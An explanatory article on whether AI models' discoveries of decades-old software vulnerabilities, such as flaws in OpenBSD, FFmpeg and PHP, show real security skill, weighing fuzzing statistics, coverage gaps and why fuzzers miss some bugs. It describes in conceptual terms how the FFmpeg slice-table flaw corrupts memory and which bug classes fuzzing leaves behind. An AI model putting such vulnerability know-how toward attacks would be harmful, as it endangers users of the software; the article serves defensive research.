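# Long-dormant bugs as evidence of AI security skill

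## What is claimed when an AI finds a decades-old bug?

A bug is any flaw in a computer program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to cause harm, such as by crashing a machine, reading private data or running commands on someone else's server. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities so that the people who maintain the software can fix them, while criminals and spies look for them to use in attacks. A long-dormant bug is a vulnerability found only many years after programmers wrote the code that contains it, or made that code unsafe with a later change.

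Since 2025, companies that build AI models or sell security services have announced long-dormant bugs that an AI model found in widely used and well-tested software. The bugs range from about 15 to more than 30 years old, and both the companies and the press treat them as evidence of the models' abilities. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with examples that included a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the examples a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". When two flaws in the programming language PHP became public that October, Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, wrote that the discovery proves AI "can uncover critical flaws humans missed for decades".

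In this sentence, Sabin treats the fact that people missed the flaws for decades as evidence that AI can do something those people could not. That inference depends on assumptions about how hard people had looked and what the model knew beforehand.

### The working vocabulary

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it, so they have had zero days to fix it. A public vulnerability often gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and may also get a severity score from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read), but its public dashboard counted only 230 CVE entries and 629 fixes. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing any notice.

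Much of the testing done on old software is fuzzing, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer for a video player, for example, generates millions of malformed video files and records which ones crash the player. A small program called a harness passes the inputs to the code being tested, and this determines which code the fuzzer tests. If the harness never calls a function, directly or indirectly, the fuzzer can run for ten years without testing it. The usual measure of how much has been tested is coverage, the share of a program's code, or of its branches (the points where execution can go one way or another), that tests have executed. Google offers open-source projects a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that fuzzes them continuously.

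Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved for a piece of data. These errors may have no visible effect when they happen. Researchers use sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors as a program runs, to help fuzzers catch more of these errors and to confirm that reported bugs are real.

A language model by itself only produces text. To search for bugs, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, chooses what it reads and checks what it reports. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described the simple scaffold they used at Anthropic. They ran many copies of the model without Internet access, directed each copy to a different file, and let it run the program to test its suspicions. Another copy screened the reports for bugs that were real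 and important. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but the researchers call that figure meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody could have picked out that run in advance. The claim that an AI found the bug therefore describes the combined result of a model, a scaffold, a budget and the people who chose the target.

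### How a bug gets its age

Large software projects record every change to their code as a dated commit. To date a bug, someone identifies the faulty lines, finds the commit that introduced them, and counts the years from then to the discovery. Anthropic's figure of 27 years for the OpenBSD flaw counts from 1998, when OpenBSD's developers added the networking feature that contains it. Subtracting 1998 from the calendar year of the discovery gives 28, so these figures are accurate to about a year. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* dates a Linux flaw to a 2003 commit, which is older than git, the system Linux developers now use to record changes.

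A flaw can become dangerous years after it was written, and FFmpeg is the clearest case. Carlini and colleagues trace the underlying mistake to the 2003 commit that introduced FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format. The programmers had chosen a special value to mean "nothing here yet", but in very unusual circumstances a genuine value could equal it. In 2010 somebody refactored the code, reorganising it without meaning to change what it did, and this turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Anthropic gives the bug's age as 16 years, counting from 2010, though it would be 23 years if counted from 2003.

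The right count depends on what the model is being compared with. A careful human reader could have noticed the weak special value at any time after 2003, but a fuzzer detects failures, and before 2010 there was probably no dangerous failure to detect. The shorter figure is therefore the fair one for comparing the model with fuzzers, and Anthropic deserves credit for using it.

It is harder to date when the PHP flaws began and when they ended. Calif's *php2shell* (2026), written by the security firm that found the first of them, begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser published a remote vulnerability connected with PHP's memory limit, the cap on how much memory one request may use. The age given for the PHP find, 22 years, matches the time from 2004 to 2026. But Esser's vulnerability was an earlier one, and its publication year does not date the code behind the new flaws. The memory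 limit links the old flaw to the new, since The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) attributes one of the two new flaws to what PHP did when a request reached that limit at the wrong moment.

People had noticed the problem before 2026. In 2020 somebody reported it to the PHP project as a seemingly harmless out-of-memory bug, and OSTIF and Quarkslab came across it again when they audited PHP in 2024. Nobody showed either time that an attacker could exploit it, which according to Calif is why it remained unfixed after the audit. People had found the bug without recognising it as a vulnerability, so whether they "missed it for decades" depends on whether "it" means the bug or the vulnerability.

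An announcement that covers several bugs can also use the age of the oldest. In 2026, an AI system called Cipher found four flaws in EPICS, control software for particle accelerators and other large scientific installations. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who put the flaws' ages at between 14.5 and 31.5 years.

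### The main public finds

The table lists the best-known cases up to December 2026, with the dates when the finders or the press made them public. For PHP, *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports the project's own published score of 9.2 for each flaw on version 4 of the CVSS scale.

| Software | Age in years | Finder | Date | Severity | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD (operating system) | 27 | Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No score given | Carlini and colleagues |
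| FFmpeg (video library) | 16 | Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No score given; "not critical" in the finders' view | Carlini and colleagues |
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 17 | Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | "High" on Anthropic's dashboard | Carlini and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Linux NFS (network file sharing) | 23 | Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, with Claude Code | Early 2026 | No score given | InfoQ |
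| PHP (web programming language) | 22, counted from 2004 | Calif, with GPT-5.6 Sol; Wiz independently | October 2026 | 9.2 for each of two flaws | Constantin; Calif |
| EPICS (scientific control systems) | 14.5 to 31.5 | Causal Security, with Cipher | October 2026 | No score given | The IT Nerd |
| Squid (web proxy) | 29 | — | — | — | Publicised age only |
| EDK II (computer start-up firmware) | 18 | — | — | — | Publicised age only |

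The rows differ in how well they are sourced. The ages for Squid and EDK II are in circulation but have not yet been checked against a primary account. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD have a detailed technical account, written by the company that sells the model. The Linux entry comes from a news report of a conference talk by Carlini, who works for Anthropic. He used a short script to give the kernel's source files, one at a time, to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The ages for EPICS come from Krell, who was commenting on another company's find. He also said that Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS and needed three hours and forty-nine minutes.

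PHP is the only row where the software's own maintainers supplied the severity score, and its credits are the most complicated. OpenAI funded the audit Calif worked on. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a statement of 21 October 2026, credits Calif with identifying one critical flaw using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, with discovering both flaws independently. Wiz used its own system, Wiz Atlas, together with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the same OpenAI model. OpenAI presented the find as proof that AI can catch flaws this serious before criminals do, but Constantin reported that Calif said it had used generally available models without special tooling, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif writes that the first flaw surfaced a few days into the audit, after its researchers had asked "the right questions" about Esser's earlier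 work. It had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI.

### The argument from the find to the skill

Anthropic set out the fullest version of the reasoning in April 2026, and it had a practical reason for turning to zero-days. Mythos Preview had outgrown most of the company's existing tests, and tests that reuse known vulnerabilities have a defect in any case, since a model may simply remember the answer. Carlini and colleagues had seen signs of this. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had already published. They therefore looked for flaws that nobody had reported, mostly memory errors in heavily audited software. Their case for treating such finds as a test of ability comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

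1. People have audited this software so often that almost all of its easy bugs are gone.
2. The bugs that remain are hard to find.
3. A model cannot have memorised a zero-day, because a flaw that nobody knew about was not in its training data.
4. A sanitizer separates real bugs from imaginary ones, so the bug that the model reports is real.

Therefore, a model that finds such a bug has shown skill at finding vulnerabilities.

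Premises 1 and 2 can fail separately, although Carlini and colleagues treat the step from the first to the second as true "almost by definition". Premise 1, that audits have removed the easy bugs, fails if auditors and fuzzers never properly examined the code that contained the bug. Even if the audit was thorough, premise 2, that the remaining bugs are hard, fails if an easy bug can survive for another reason, such as the people who noticed it thinking it was harmless.

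Premise 3 relies on the bug being a zero-day. The researchers state without qualification that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine". The premise fails if the training data contained something close to the answer, such as a sibling fix, which is an earlier public repair of the same flaw in a related copy of the code.

The evidence for premise 4 is good for memory errors. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bug reports produced by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them proved correct. In FFmpeg, with a sanitizer as the check, Mythos Preview had produced no false positives (reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist). Premise 4 does not support the conclusion if no attacker could reach or use the error that the sanitizer detects. Its range is also limited, because a logic bug, such as a login page that lets in people it should refuse, involves no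 memory error for a sanitizer to detect. Carlini and colleagues accept that they lose their near-perfect check for such bugs, which people have to judge instead.

Anthropic reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings by November 2026 and confirmed that 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, were real bugs. These figures cover its whole programme, which includes many kinds of flaw. The confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the count does not show whether the findings are new or important.

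The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "skill" can mean at least two things here. The OpenBSD flaw depends on a combination of small mistakes that are individually easy to overlook, so finding it seems to take close reasoning. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw, by contrast, relatively simple. They conclude from its 17-year survival that scale matters, because a model can go through essentially every important file, including those a person would skip on the assumption that somebody must have checked them. That thoroughness is valuable to both defenders and attackers. But a simple flaw that lasted 17 years fits poorly with premise 2, which requires the surviving bugs to be hard ones.

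None of the four premises mentions age. Anthropic's argument is about how often people and tools have searched the code, and it uses a bug's age as a rough proxy for the number of searches. For FFmpeg, the researchers make the connection explicit, writing that every fuzzer and human reviewer since 2010 had missed the flaw. How much that adds to the bug's age of 16 years as evidence depends on what those fuzzers had tested.

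## How much does a long fuzzing campaign rule out?

Each fuzzer input has some probability, p, of triggering a given bug. If p stays the same throughout a campaign and the inputs are independent, the chance that n inputs all miss the bug is (1 − p)ⁿ. A bug that one input in a thousand triggers will usually appear within seconds, while a bug that one input in a trillion triggers may never appear. A campaign therefore tends to find bugs with a large p first, and a bug that outlasts a long campaign probably has a small p.

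p depends on the fuzzer as well as the bug. Galloway (2024), an engineer writing for Google's Project Zero security team, defines the space a fuzzer explores partly by the engine that generates the inputs, the seeds (sample files the engine starts from), and the configurations and processor types the code supports. Changing any of these can change p for the same bug.

### The price of the next bug

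Suppose that a program contains six bugs, each with a tenth of the probability of the one before it, and that a fuzzer draws its inputs independently. The formula above gives these chances of finding each bug:

| Bug | Probability per input | Within 1 million inputs | Within 10 million | Within 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
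| C | 1 in 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| D | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| E | 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| F | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Expected number of bugs found | | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

Each tenfold increase in inputs yields about one more bug. The first increase in the table requires 9 million extra inputs, and the next requires 90 million. Repeating an old result is much easier. Ten machines can rerun a one-machine campaign in a tenth of the time, because the number of inputs needed is the same.

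Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found this pattern in real programs. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four CPU-years (a CPU-year is one processor working for a year). Of these programs, 25 came from a Google test suite in which every program contains a known vulnerability. On that suite, using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to expose the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But when the time was fixed, each doubling of the machines added only a roughly constant number of new vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation. On some programs, extra machines helped even less. In 45 minutes, 64 machines covered no more of the network analyser Wireshark than eight did.

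The extra machines in this study were hypothetical. Böhme and Falk recorded single-machine runs and divided the time stamps, which assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. Real machines would lose time on coordination, so finding a new bug would take more computing power than the study estimates. The result also requires the probabilities of the bugs to span many orders of magnitude, as they do in the table, and would not hold if all the bugs were equally likely. Böhme and Falk simulated up to 1,000 discoverable behaviours with such widely spread probabilities and obtained roughly the same straight line, though they offer the simulation as an explanation, not a proof.

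The number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the number of bugs found, so a bug's age is weaker evidence of its difficulty. At a constant speed, ten years of fuzzing generates ten times as many inputs as one year, which is enough to find about one more bug according to the table. Fuzzing removes most of the easy bugs early. Fuzzers and computers improved while FFmpeg was being tested, so later fuzzing probably removed more bugs than this calculation suggests.

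### Estimating what remains

A tester who has found no bugs does not know how likely an input is to trigger any that remain. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) addresses this problem with a method from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but can use the species found only once to estimate how much the sample missed. In Böhme's model, each test input is a specimen, and its species is what the program does with that input, such as the execution path through the code together with whether the program crashed.

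The discovery probability is the probability that the next input will belong to a species that no earlier input belonged to. It is usually estimated as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of singletons (species seen exactly once) and n is the number of inputs so far. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces this estimator to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing the image library libjpeg-turbo with AFL. After 12 hours AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated discovery probability was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had generated 124.8 million inputs and had taken 95 paths exactly once, so the estimate fell to about 8 in 10 million, or one in 1.3 million. AFL should therefore need at least 1.3 million more inputs to reach a path it had not yet taken.

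A related formula estimates the total number of species, here paths, by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₁ is the number seen exactly once (singletons) and f₂ the number seen exactly twice (doubletons). At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 447 singletons and 70 doubletons. The estimated total was therefore about 6,370, of which AFL had found about 78%. By the end of the week, the estimate had settled at 5,408 paths, and AFL had found 5,392 of them. The library did not crash on any of the 973 million inputs.

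Triggering a new vulnerability counts as discovering a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one cannot exceed the discovery probability. This bound does little to limit how many vulnerabilities remain. If a program had a thousand vulnerabilities, each with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being triggered by a given input, the chance of an input triggering any of them would be at most 1 in 10 billion. A campaign as long as Böhme's would then have only about a 9% chance of finding even one. Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computation, in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. If he is right, we can expect a new search method to find something even in the best-tested program.

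The bound also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so it doesn't apply to code that the fuzzer cannot reach. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out that no method can decide in general which code that is. In a second 2018 paper, *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme adds that the guarantee covers only flaws that the sanitizer can recognise. It protects against an attacker who has a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more computing power than the tester. It does not cover an attacker who works in some other way, such as by reading the code.

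*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback give figures that are too low for greybox fuzzers such as AFL and LibFuzzer. Greybox fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and build later inputs from them. This feedback means that each discovery can bring the fuzzer closer to a particular bug, so p rises as the campaign goes on. The paper calls this adaptive bias, and a tester who trusts estimates that ignore it will stop too soon.

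Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the opposite direction, which arises when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can reach many new pieces at once. In their example, the first input covers 23 pieces, so f₁/n equals 23, which cannot be a probability. The formula then estimates the coverage rate, the expected number of new pieces per input. That rate is always at least the discovery probability, which is always at least the residual risk, the probability that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug.

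Lee and Böhme's replacement counts the inputs that contain at least one singleton and divides by n, so 23 new pieces reached by the same input count once. On eight benchmark programs, its median error was a fifth of the older formula's. A tester who used the older formula to decide when to stop would waste seven times as much time as one who used the replacement.

These findings are compatible because the 2021 paper is about probabilities that change during a campaign, while Lee and Böhme's is about treating connected discoveries as separate. An estimate of residual risk can therefore be too high or too low.

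Any estimate also applies only to the version of the program that the fuzzer tested. *Raise or Check?* (2026) presents a method for predicting the days when changes to a project's code make extra fuzzing worthwhile, and tests it on data from 15 OSS-Fuzz projects with 968 vulnerability reports in total. In simulation, the strategy with the fewest fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found still needed about 92. New changes matter less for long-dormant bugs, whose code has usually been available to fuzzers for years.

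### Five million executions of one line

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound the failure rate of a test that has never failed. Suppose that n independent trials have produced no failure. The largest failure rate reasonably compatible with this record, called the 95% upper bound, is the p for which n clean trials would happen one time in 20, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

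Five million clean trials thus give an upper bound of 3 divided by 5 million, or 6 in 10 million. A bug that only one input in 10 million triggers is below that bound, and it would have a 61% chance of going undetected in all five million trials.

The widely quoted figure of five million for the FFmpeg flaw comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which on 7 April announced a programme to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's account, it is the number of times testing tools had run the faulty line without detecting the flaw.

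Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic wrote that some of the bugs the model found had survived "millions of automated security tests", and a reader could easily confuse the two statements. Anthropic does not explain which tools it included, what period the count covers, or how it counted the tests. The technical account that Carlini and colleagues published the same day gives no such figure.

An execution of a line is a poor substitute for an independent trial, because one input can execute the line many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test video has 100 frames, that FFmpeg divides each frame into 1,000 blocks, and that the line runs once per block. One video then produces 100,000 executions, and 50 produce five million. If each video counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6%, which is 100,000 times weaker than the 6 in 10 million from counting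 executions. The videos are not independent either, since a fuzzer like AFL makes new files by altering old ones.

A fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without testing the condition that triggers the bug. A calendar program that fails only on 29 February would pass five million tests on dates in March, even if every test ran the faulty line. The FFmpeg flaw is similar because it needs a coincidence of values that ordinary videos do not come near. If a fuzzer's way of altering files almost never produces that coincidence, we should expect it to miss the bug however many times it runs the line.

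Five million inputs is also not a large number by fuzzing standards. Google (2014) described fuzzing FFmpeg for more than two years, first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000, which led to over a thousand fixes. Even at one input per second per core, 2,000 cores generate five million inputs in 42 minutes. The flaw was already dangerous during that campaign and remained after it, which is better evidence of its rarity than the number of executions.

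If Anthropic's count is right, testing tools reached the line in FFmpeg five million times and still missed the flaw. In many real fuzzing setups, no harness leads the fuzzer to some parts of the code, but that would not explain why this flaw survived.

### Hard for a fuzzer, hard for a reader

Anthropic's argument depends on the surviving bugs being hard to find. The fuzzing record supports only the narrower claim that the fuzzers used were unlikely to generate inputs that trigger them. Even for fuzzers, this difficulty can change. Böhme and Falk quote a reply to their work in which Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

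The value of p may hardly matter for a method that reads code. Someone who reads the calendar program and sees that it always gives February 28 days will think of leap years. That takes the same effort whether the failure affects one input in a thousand or one in a billion. The corresponding step in FFmpeg is to ask whether real data could match the programmers' special value. *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice table sentinel collision* reports that several other teams soon showed their own AI tools could find the flaw by reading the source code, without Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already published the answer, so their success is weaker evidence than a first discovery, but it is consistent with the flaw being much harder to trigger with random inputs than to notice in the code.

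Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (least severe) to 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades and took full control of the program in ten cases. Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, did far worse, but each still caused between 150 and 175 crashes in the lowest grade and about 100 in the next. Some of these crashes may come from recent code or from code that the fuzzers had barely tested. Even so, weaker models could find bugs that remained in continuously fuzzed projects. The large gap between the models is better evidence of Mythos Preview's skill than the survival of any one bug, because all the models were tested on the same targets.

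Surviving a fuzzer could still be indirect evidence that a bug is hard to find by reading the code. Fuzzing removes the bugs that common inputs trigger, and a reader would probably notice some of those first too, because they affect the program's everyday behaviour. The remaining bugs would then be harder for readers to find, on average. Böhme's statistics cover only fuzzers, so they cannot be used to estimate the size of this effect. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the bugs that fuzzers miss with the bugs that human reviewers miss in the same code.

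## Which bugs do fuzzers leave behind?

Fuzzers can run on a program for years without executing most of its code, yet people usually apply the label "heavily fuzzed" to the whole program. OSS-Fuzz publishes daily coverage reports for its projects, so outsiders can check how much of a program's code the fuzzers execute.

### Seven years of fuzzing, a fifth of the code

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which serious vulnerabilities went undetected despite years in OSS-Fuzz. The author audits open-source software for GitHub Security Lab and promotes their own fuzzing framework.

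Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, uses GStreamer to play media files and make thumbnails of them. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years when the GitHub researcher discovered 29 vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The project had only two active harnesses, with coverage of about 19%. The encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had coverage of 93%. GitHub doesn't say how many of the 29 flaws were in untested code, but gives the low coverage as the main reason so many survived. One person found all 29, but if an AI had found them, its makers could truthfully have said that the flaws had survived seven years of continuous fuzzing.

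Poppler, the library that Ubuntu's document viewer uses to display PDFs, was fuzzed more thoroughly, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But another researcher at the lab showed that an attacker could take over a computer if its user opened one malicious document. The flaw was in DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. The viewer includes it by default, but the OSS-Fuzz build left it out, so Poppler's coverage figure didn't account for it. Poppler also relies on font and image libraries that apparently lacked coverage instrumentation, so the fuzzer could run them but couldn't detect when an input reached new code inside them.

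Exiv2 reads and writes the descriptive data in image files, such as the date of a photograph. It joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and fuzzing uncovered several vulnerabilities, but more than three years later other researchers were still reporting new ones. GitHub says such bugs survive because testers concentrate on decoding, where a program reads a file that an attacker may have sent, and neglect encoding, where it writes one. Encoding flaws matter too, because many services convert uploaded images automatically.

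Coverage percentages can also make a project look better tested than it is. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2025) explains that OSS-Fuzz counts only the lines left after the compiler removes code that no harness can reach. In many projects, the removed code drops out of the total instead of counting as untested, so a project can report 60% coverage when fuzzers have run much less than 60% of its code.

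### When fuzzing stops without anyone noticing

A harness can also become less effective as programmers change the software it tests. Görz and colleagues followed 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, with 9,609 harness versions, from 2016 to 2024. On average, coverage fell only slightly when nobody updated the harness. This supports companies that cite long fuzzing records, since a harness that worked well one year probably still worked well the next.

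However, about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. The averages also exclude harnesses that no longer compiled. For the projects in the study, 18% of daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

Fuzzing of the data-transfer tool curl was ineffective for about a year, starting at the end of 2022, because OpenSSL, which curl's fuzzing build needed, no longer compiled. Some harnesses still worked, so the build as a whole did not fail and the developers did not notice. They fixed the problem in early 2024. Counting curl's years in OSS-Fuzz would therefore overstate how long it was effectively fuzzed.

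A very common bug can have a similar effect. If almost every input that reaches some point in a program crashes there, the fuzzer cannot test the code past that point until someone fixes the crash. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects. Google's system had checked 16,211 of them for this effect and labelled 1,773, or 11%, as blocking further fuzzing.

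### What full coverage leaves out

Fuzzers could miss bugs even if they executed every line of a program. Most popular fuzzers measure coverage by edges. An edge is a step from one uninterrupted stretch of instructions to another, such as the step a program takes when a condition is true. A greybox fuzzer normally discards an input that takes only edges that earlier inputs took, even if it puts the program into a new state.

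Edge coverage does not record the values of variables. In GitHub's example, a function in a small web server ran 1,910 times during fuzzing without a failure, although it divides by zero if a number sent by the client has one particular value. If that number can be any 32-bit value (about 4.3 billion possibilities) and the fuzzer picks evenly among them, 1,910 attempts have about a one in two million chance of hitting the bad one. Real fuzzers do not pick evenly, but edge coverage does not guide them towards the bad value, because every harmless value takes the same edges.

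A tester can add value coverage, which rewards inputs that give a variable a value in a new range. Tracking every variable would overwhelm the fuzzer, so the tester has to choose which ones to track. GitHub's researcher says this choice depends mostly on experience.

Edge coverage also doesn't record the order of events. Suppose a photo editor applies five filters from the same loop, once each. All 120 possible orders take the same edges, from the loop to each filter and back. A fuzzer that has tried one order won't keep an input just because it produces another, even if one of the other 119 corrupts memory. Context-sensitive coverage reduces this problem by also recording what ran just before each edge. GitHub's researcher aims for more than 90% edge coverage but considers anything above 60% very good for context-sensitive coverage, so even a careful tester leaves many combinations untried.

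Fuzzers also limit the size of each input and how long the program may spend on it, because large or slow inputs reduce the number of tests they can run. GitHub reports that AFL's size limit is 1 megabyte, and that a flaw in the library libxml2 needs an input more than a thousand times larger. Another researcher at GitHub's lab found a flaw in Poppler that took 12 hours to trigger, whereas fuzzers usually allow each input well under a second. GitHub recommends other methods for bugs like these, including manual code review.

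### How the FFmpeg flaw survived

The FFmpeg flaw is in the code for H.264 video, which divides each frame into one or more slices, each with many small square blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the boundary between two blocks, it sometimes has to check whether both belong to the same slice. Carlini and colleagues explain that it looks this up in a table of each block's slice number. FFmpeg first fills the table with the special value from 2003, which marks positions not yet assigned to a slice, then replaces it with slice numbers as it decodes the frame.

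The marker is a number, and FFmpeg had no check to stop the slice counter from reaching it. If a slice got that number, every position that still held the marker would appear to belong to that slice, including positions beyond the edge of the picture. FFmpeg would then treat a nonexistent block as a real neighbour and write outside its reserved memory. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so their counters never come near the marker's value.

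After the 2010 refactor, a fuzzer with a sanitizer could have detected the flaw, but only if it produced a frame with enough slices. FFmpeg has a fuzzing harness, *target_dec_fuzzer.c*, that developers can compile separately for each media format, including H.264. Testing tools also reached the faulty line, by Anthropic's count, but they missed the flaw because they didn't run the line with the value that makes it fail.

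*Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (Rawat, 2026) explains in more detail why fuzzers miss this flaw. Fuzzers tend to use small inputs, but triggering the flaw takes a frame with an extremely large number of slices, each of which must pass the decoder's validity checks. Random changes to a file are very unlikely to produce such a frame. Coverage feedback helps little, because an additional slice mostly runs the same code again. AFL and LibFuzzer record roughly how often an edge runs, but they treat all counts of 128 or more alike, so additional slices soon stop registering as new coverage.

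Rawat's explanation fits GitHub's description of values and input size, but he reasons from the code and reports no fuzzing experiment. He was also presenting his own bug-finding tool, which he applied to FFmpeg after Anthropic announced the flaw.

FFmpeg's harness caps the size of a frame, the number of decoding steps and the total number of pixels decoded. Niedermayer (2019), in *tools/target_dec_fuzzer*, proposed the cap on total pixels to reduce "uninteresting timeouts". Galloway describes an optional limit on frame size in the harness for dav1d, another video decoder. Such limits are sensible, because a fuzzer that spends a minute on one video could have tested thousands of smaller ones, but they also prevent the fuzzer from reaching some states of the program. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Rawat blame these caps for the missed flaw, so their role is unknown.

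Carlini and colleagues argue that the flaw's survival points to a "qualitative difference" that advanced language models provide. The details better support a difference between models and fuzzers than one between models and human reviewers, who also find bugs by reading code.

### When continuous fuzzing stops finding bugs

If fuzzers have found no new bugs in a program for a long time, they may have already found all the ones they can reach. Several research groups have used OSS-Fuzz's records to study how the number of bugs found changes over the years.

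*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, nearly all of which have one session a day. Fuzzers found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The rate first fell below 5% in session 26, after about a month, and then stayed around a median of 2.19% for the rest of the more than 2,000 sessions studied. At that rate, an average project would have about eight sessions a year that find a bug, so fuzzing finds bugs much less often after the first month but does not normally stop finding them.

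Many of the later finds are probably bugs introduced after fuzzing began. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) collected 44,102 OSS-Fuzz issues and traced 8,114 to the change that probably introduced the bug. Of these, 47% were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz find. The number of finds fell over time in 94.6% of projects, but when the researchers excluded bugs that predated fuzzing, it fell in only 51.9%. OSS-Fuzz therefore seems to find many old bugs soon after a project joins, and then to catch new ones as programmers introduce them.

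For 8,048 of the issues, Keller and colleagues also calculated the time from a bug's introduction to its repair. The median was 324 days. Developers fixed bugs a median of two days after detection, so most of that time passed before a fuzzer found the bug. The 324-day median does not show how unusual a 16-year-old flaw like FFmpeg's is, because the sample contains only bugs that fuzzers found.

The same researchers compared the types of bugs fuzzers found with the types in the public CVE entries for the same projects. Only 9.2% of 18,794 fuzzing bugs matched, which suggests that fuzzing reveals little about many kinds of vulnerability. The figure probably understates the overlap, because Keller and colleagues could match only 31 of OSS-Fuzz's 80 crash types to a vulnerability type in the CVE entries, and Ding and Le Goues found that people rarely request CVE entries for vulnerabilities that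 OSS-Fuzz finds.

Fuzzers tend to find bugs when something changes, such as the code or the harness. Shirai and colleagues compared coverage before and after 5,465 bug reports. It had risen in 52% of cases and fallen in 28%, which they think probably reflects large changes to the code. Coverage stayed the same in 61% of sessions where the fuzzer found no bug. Görz and colleagues saw a burst of bug discoveries in the first days after developers updated a harness, even after allowing for how much of the project's code had changed. Ding and Le Goues also found that discoveries came in spikes, with slow periods between them.

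Many long-dormant bugs are in old code that programmers rarely edit. If the fuzzing harness for that code also stays the same, new finds should become rare even if bugs remain. A long period without finds may mean only that fuzzing with that harness has found all the bugs it can.

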